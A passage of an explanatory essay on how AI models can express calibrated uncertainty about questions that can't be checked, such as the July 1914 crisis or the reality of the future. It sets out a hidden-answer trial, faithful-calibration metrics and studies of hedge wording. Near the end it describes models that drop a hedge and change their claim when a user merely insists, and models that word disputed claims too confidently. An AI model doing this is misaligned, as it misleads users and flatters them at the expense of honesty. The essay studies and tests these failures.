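Shulman's plan would have better prospects if philosophy worked much like other subjects, as the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks it does. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* summarises his view that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. In his view, its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another, and it advances more through small contributions by thousands of researchers than through the visions of a few geniuses.

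According to the post, if philosophy shares most of its methods with science, an AI that can do scientific research should be able to do philosophical research too, and if progress comes in small steps, many copies of an AI could work on separate parts of a problem at once.

Wei Dai doubts this. He argues that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods people use in each don't look very similar. He thinks it would therefore be a suspicious coincidence if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. The post's writer tentatively agrees with him.

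Commenters on the post gave two more reasons for doubt. First, philosophy has nothing comparable to the formal logic of mathematics, or even to science's idealised mathematical theory of how to learn from evidence. Second, scientists can settle on definitions and move on, whereas philosophers keep asking whether the definitions were right. Much of the dispute about time, for example, concerns what "exist" and "real" mean. Someone replied that other sciences use words and concepts too, so the difference may be only one of degree.

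Even if Williamson is right that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another, that wouldn't guarantee that calibration carries over. Damani and colleagues' model had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on the task it was trained on, but 0.21 on ordinary subjects such as mathematics, science and trivia. The model was small, and newer ones may do better, but ordinary differences between subjects can be enough to make a model's confidence unreliable.

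Developers also can't correct overconfidence in philosophy the way they can in other subjects. A developer who finds that her model is overconfident about chemistry can train it on more chemistry questions. If it is overconfident about whether the future is real, she can't find out, even if philosophers and chemists use similar methods.

### A hidden-answer trial

A developer can test whether calibration carries over to questions that only look uncheckable. She needs questions whose answers she has kept from the model, and that the model can't tell apart from questions that really are uncheckable.

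1. Collect the questions. Good sources include simulated histories that researchers can rerun, randomised trials that have not yet reported, and historical disputes that a newly opened archive has settled since the model's training data ended. The developer should write the answer key before the model sees any of the questions.
2. Rewrite them to resemble the target. "How many control participants were employed after a year?" gives away that a trial exists. "How many of these people would have found work without the course?" does not.
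3. Mix in real uncheckable questions and ask another model to pick out the ones with hidden answers. If it does much better than chance, the wording or subject is giving them away, and the developer should rewrite or replace those questions.
4. Train the model's confidence on other subjects only, such as mathematics, trivia and short-range forecasts. Then complete all the remaining training, including any RLHF, because users will get the finished model.
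5. Ask the finished model for credences and score them against the hidden answers. Score the base model and a version trained only for correctness on the same questions, to see whether the confidence training made any difference.
6. Report the results separately for each source, from the most familiar kind of question to the least.

The trial needs a fairly large number of questions. Suppose the model makes 400 claims with about 80% confidence and 64% of them are true. If the claims are independent, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the 16-point gap is far too large to be chance. With 25 claims, the standard error would be nearly 10 points and the same gap would be much less conclusive. Ten questions about one simulated war don't count as ten independent tests, so the developer should use many different histories.

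How the gap between confidence and accuracy varies across sources matters as much as its average. If the gap is 2 points on new trivia, 7 on forecasts and 16 on simulated counterfactuals, the developer should expect a gap of at least 16 points on the Sarajevo question and shouldn't let the model state 80% there without a warning. If the gap stays near 2 points on all three, she has better grounds for relying on the model's estimate. Even then, disputes whose answers eventually turn up may differ from those whose answers never do. For example, an archive can reveal what the German chancellor intended in July 1914, but not what he would have done in 1917.

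The developer has no answers to check the model against on whether the future is real or how much distant lives matter. She can still run the trial on the factual claims in the model's arguments, such as what a policy will do over the next year, and judge the rest of each argument on its reasons.

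## Putting the uncertainty into words

A model can have a reasonable credence about 1914 and still mislead the person who asked. Suppose its credence that a general war would have come by 1920 is 0.55, but it writes that war "would very likely have come anyway". Most readers take those words to mean about 85%, so the wording overstates the model's credence. One reader takes them as a near guarantee, which is more than the words mean.

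A language model's choice of hedge (a word such as "probably" that weakens a claim) can reflect the evidence, but it can also reflect the model's training text and raters' dislike of doubt. The model has no built-in step that looks up its level of confidence and picks the matching word.

### Faithful calibration

Faithful calibration is the match between how decisively a model words each statement and how confident it is internally. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave a formula for it:

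faithfulness = 1 − average over statements of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the statement, judging only from the answer's wording. The researchers had another language model play the reader, after checking its ratings of common phrases against a survey of people. To estimate internal confidence, they asked the original model the same question 20 more times:

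internal confidence = 1 − (repeated answers that contradict the statement ÷ all repeated answers)

Here is an invented three-sentence answer about Sarajevo.

| Statement | Decisiveness | Repeats that contradict it | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Germany had promised to help Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack." | 1.00 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "A general war would almost certainly have come by 1920." | 0.95 | 9 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
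| "Britain might have stayed out of it." | 0.40 | 6 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The average gap is 0.23, so the answer scores 0.77. Its wording is too confident about the war and too tentative about Britain. Changing "almost certainly" to "slightly more likely than not" and "might" to "would probably" would bring the score close to 1. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it also works for questions that can't be checked. However, it can't show whether 0.55 was a sensible credence.

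Researchers compare models by averaging the score evenly over all levels of internal confidence, so a model that states everything flatly gets 0.5. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple instructions to express uncertainty, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. Longer instructions to reflect on their own certainty improved the models' faithfulness by up to 61%.

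These averages are worse than they look, because a model that gave every statement a hedge conveying 50% confidence would score 0.75 by the same arithmetic, even though its hedges would give the reader no useful information. A tester should therefore also check that hedges get stronger as confidence falls. When Liu and colleagues compared average decisiveness with average confidence across question sets, they found no significant correlation for 14 of the 16 models.

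Improving a model's confidence numbers doesn't necessarily fix its wording. In the same study, two methods for making confidence match accuracy reduced GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on a set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and 0.21 with the other. A developer who has calibrated her model on checkable questions still has to test how it words its uncertainty.

### How a model can be steadily confident about something nobody knows

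According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a faithful "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. On the Sarajevo question, a model might answer "war" 20 times out of 20 because the evidence is strong, because most of the books in its training data give that answer, or because its developer trained it on majority votes. Its internal confidence is 1 in all three cases, so the faithful wording is "war would have come".

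The method can also penalize an honest hedge. Suppose a model answers "probably war, about 55%" all 20 times. The procedure ignores hedges when it compares answers, so it finds none that contradict "war would have come" and puts the model's internal confidence at 1. The hedge then lowers the model's score by 0.45, the difference between 1 and 0.55. A tester can avoid this by treating "the chance of war was about 55%" as the statement and counting how many repeats give a figure within, say, ten percentage points of it.

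Other ways of estimating internal confidence give different results. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared three of them on the same chains of reasoning in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, the average estimate was 0.82 using the model's internal states, 0.61 using the probabilities of its words, and 0.70 using resampling of each step. The model answered 11% of those questions correctly. The estimates concern steps of reasoning, and an answer can be wrong even when many of its steps are sound, so a developer shouldn't read any of the three as the chance that the answer is right.

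### Whether models use hedges consistently

A model might use "perhaps" at a different level of confidence than people do, but use it consistently. Readers could then learn how much confidence each of its hedges indicates. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), Liu and Cohan tested whether models are at least this consistent, using 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences containing it. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge on new questions. The table shows the results for four of the models.

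| Model | Average error, same kind of task | Average error, other tasks | Spread of confidence between hedges | Agreement between tasks on the order of hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure of 0.08 means its internal confidence was nearly the same whenever it hedged, which also makes its small errors less impressive. GPT-5's hedges kept their meaning fairly well within one kind of task but not between tasks, so someone who had learned from trivia how much confidence its "probably" expressed would misjudge it on law.

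The agreement on order looks better, but much of it came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, Qwen3-32B's agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The models were much better at recognizing when to hedge than at distinguishing "probably" from "possibly". Larger models were more consistent but no better at keeping their hedges distinct.

Models are especially bad at expressing how firm an estimate is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood, and had them choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. On a scale where 1 means the choice of phrase always followed the numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and 0.37 for certainty. All the models kept to middling phrases like "somewhat certain", and stating the summary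 figures in the prompt didn't help.

The certainty test was harsh because, at a probability of 0.5, even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points. "Somewhat certain" was therefore rarely an absurd description, yet models lost points for leaving phrases unused. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured certainty by the variance instead. Still, readers need the certainty phrase to tell a historian who is sure the chance of war was 0.6 from one who thinks it was either 0.3 or 0.9, since both would say "probably".

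### How people read hedges

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on how models and people express doubt, reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The word suggests a higher probability when the event is common and, among equally common events, when the event is more serious. A reader may therefore take "a general war was possible" as a stronger claim than "a trade dispute was possible".

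The confidence a hedge expresses may also vary by language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 hedged answers might express. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower values than the others to phrases meant to express high confidence. The comparison is rough because each language had only seven to ten participants and the phrases differed between languages, but developers shouldn't assume that a translated "probably" expresses the same confidence as the original.

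Models interpret these words differently from people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected an average of 336 human ratings for each of 115 expressions and found that models often attach much less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions and found that the models rated them as more probable than people do, again with the largest difference for "possible".

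A model that took "possible" to mean 60% might use the word when it was 60% sure, and a typical reader would take it to mean 42%. The model would then sound too cautious. But when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had models choose words for given probabilities, all nine tended to choose words that overstated them, although GPT-5.4 did so by only 0.01 on average. How a model interprets a word evidently doesn't determine how it uses that word, so developers need to test its writing directly.

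*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the combined effect of both gaps. Its 301 participants read models' explanations of their answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. For people reading the ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly trusted the models too much.

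Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Some explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where that opening matched the model's internal confidence, people's trust followed the model's accuracy more closely. People's own answers didn't improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Someone asking about the July crisis often lacks that knowledge too.

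These models are old, but newer work suggests that the placement of a warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, an experiment from May 2026, compared warnings attached to individual words, to relations within the answer and to the whole answer. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches. A single mark on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Detailed warnings can make an answer look already checked, which is especially dangerous when nobody can check the conclusion but the reader could still check the premises.

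### Choosing words to fit the confidence

One remedy is to choose hedges according to how people interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes fine-tuning in which a model's internal confidence determines the phrase. The match is based on a summary of earlier studies that places 35 expressions between "impossible" and "definite". But the training examples can go out of date. Yona and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model has since learned a fact, training it to answer "I don't know" about that fact teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have.

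Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite the answer afterwards. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the range of probabilities that different readers would take from the original answer.
2. Move the average of that range up or down, using a correction fitted to questions with known answers.
3. Look up hedges whose usual range is closest to the corrected one.
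4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges.

On three sets of questions with answer keys, this improved calibration by up to 58% and a measure called faithfulness by up to 66%. Faithfulness here means how unsurprised a reader would be to learn the truth, so measuring it requires an answer key, as does the second step. For the Sarajevo question, a developer could replace that step with a credence from a hidden-answer trial or an expert panel. She should also replace the list of hedges, because its ratings came from language models, which don't interpret hedges quite as people do. She could keep the rest of the method.

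Adding a number, as in "probably, about 55%", removes most of the doubt about what "probably" means, but it doesn't make the estimate any better. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that the percentages models stated were worse calibrated than their verbal hedges, and that both were worse calibrated than estimates from repeated answers or from the probabilities of the answer letters.

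### One hedge, four messages

Even when readers understand exactly what a 50% confidence score means, it doesn't show them why the model is uncertain. Yona and colleagues argue that no single score can show this, because the cause may be missing knowledge, an ambiguous question or uncertainty about which values to apply. On uncheckable questions, "it's hard to say" can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different response from the reader.

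| Message | Clearer wording | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is thin | "Few documents bear on this, and they fit both views." | Look for more evidence |
| Experts disagree | "Historians who have read the same documents disagree about how Germany would have reacted." | Compare the arguments on that point |
| The answer depends on your values | "The facts don't decide this. It depends on what you think we owe to strangers." | Work out what they value |
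| There may be no answer | "Once we agree on what the words mean, there may be nothing left to be right about." | Reword the question or drop it |

When several messages apply, the answer should attach each one to the part of the question it concerns. An answer should also say what would change the model's estimate. This helps check the hedge, since "a new archive could change my mind" makes no sense if the doubt is about values.

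### Three answers rewritten

The credences below are the invented ones from earlier examples.

A poor answer to the Sarajevo question: "It's difficult to say for certain, but war may well have broken out anyway."

A better answer would be, "If Princip had missed both the archduke and his wife, I think a war involving Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and France by the end of 1920 would still have been slightly more likely than not, at about 55%. The alliances and war plans are well documented, so my doubt is mostly about what Germany would have done as Russia grew stronger, which historians dispute. I'd say 70% if Germany would have struck early and 30% if it would have become more cautious. I think an early strike was more likely, by about five to three, because German leaders could see the change coming. Evidence that they were ready to accept a defensive strategy would lower my estimate,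 but no archive can show how those years would have gone."

"May well" could have meant anything from 30% to 80%. The new version separates the documented facts from the disputed judgement. It also gives a reason for thinking an early strike more likely, which Answer B in the sample rubric left out.

"This is a deep question with no definitive answer, and many perspectives are valid" is a poor answer to the question of whether past, present and future are equally real.

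It would be better to answer, "Philosophers disagree, and no known experiment could settle it. I think 'yes' is the most likely answer, at a little under 50%, mainly because relativity gives no reason to single out one present. I'd put 'no' at about 25%, since there could be a special present that physics doesn't detect. That leaves about 30% for there being no fact of the matter. I'd move towards 'no' if physicists found evidence of a special present. If both sides could state all their beliefs without the word 'real' and found they no longer disagreed, I'd conclude that they had only been using the word differently."

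The poor version didn't make clear whether the answer was unknown or didn't exist. "Many perspectives are valid" also suggested that the views could all be right at once, which eternalists and presentists both deny.

If someone asks how much people living 10,000 years from now should count, a poor answer would be "It's uncertain how much weight future generations deserve, and reasonable people disagree."

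A better answer is, "Part of this depends on your values. Their welfare counts in full if you don't discount it, but for only about 0.00005 of ours if you discount it by 0.1% a year. The chance that humanity dies out first is a reason to expect fewer people, but not to care less about those who do live. Apart from allowing for that chance, you won't want a discount if you think a date of birth can't matter morally, but you may want one if you think we owe more to people closer to us. Some philosophers think there is a correct weight whatever anyone feels, so you could be mistaken, but no observation would show it. New estimates of the extinction risk would change my advice on what to do, but not how much each life should count."

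These answers are much longer than the ones they replace, and participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more, whether or not the explanations were right. An AI system should therefore give its verdict and main hedge first, and cut any sentence that doesn't help the reader judge the answer.

### Signs that the wording has failed

The easiest failure to spot is using the same disclaimer on every topic. A developer can check for this by collecting the hedging sentences from a few hundred answers, removing the names and dates, and asking someone to match each sentence with its question. If "experts continue to debate this complex issue" would fit equally well in answers about Sarajevo, the reality of the future, and whether the universe began five minutes ago, readers learn nothing from it about any of them.

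When a percentage has no basis, the problem is harder to notice if the figure is precise, because precision looks careful. If a model gives the chance of war as 57.3%, the developer should ask it again in 20 fresh conversations. If the answers range from 40% to 75%, "somewhere between 40% and 75%" is the more honest answer. She should also ask what inputs the model used and check whether they produce 57.3%.

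A confidence figure can also be unrelated to the answer it is attached to. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score that depended only on how hard the question was. Its calibration error was almost perfect, at 0.01, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. They propose two tests that need no answer key. Confidence should stay the same when the answer is reworded, and it should change when the answer's meaning changes. Across 11 models, most of the ten methods they tried passed the first test but did badly on the second. For Sarajevo, a developer can show the model one essay concluding that war would have come and another concluding that peace would have lasted, then ask how confident it is in each conclusion. If it answers 80% both times, the figure reflects the topic or the style of the essays.

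An AI system can also hedge the wrong claim. "Germany may have promised to support Austria-Hungary, so war was unavoidable" hedges a documented promise and states a disputed conclusion as fact. An answer like this could still have a reasonable average decisiveness score, so the tester has to compare decisiveness with confidence for each statement.

Finally, models sometimes drop a hedge when the user pushes. A user who types "stop hedging, yes or no?" has asked for a shorter answer but given no evidence about 1914. "Probably, but only just" respects the request, whereas "Yes, war was inevitable" changes the claim. A developer can test for this by recording the model's estimate, then insisting on a different answer in one conversation and supplying a relevant document in another, and asking for the estimate again in each. Insistence alone should leave the estimate near 55%, while the document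 should move it in the direction the evidence supports.
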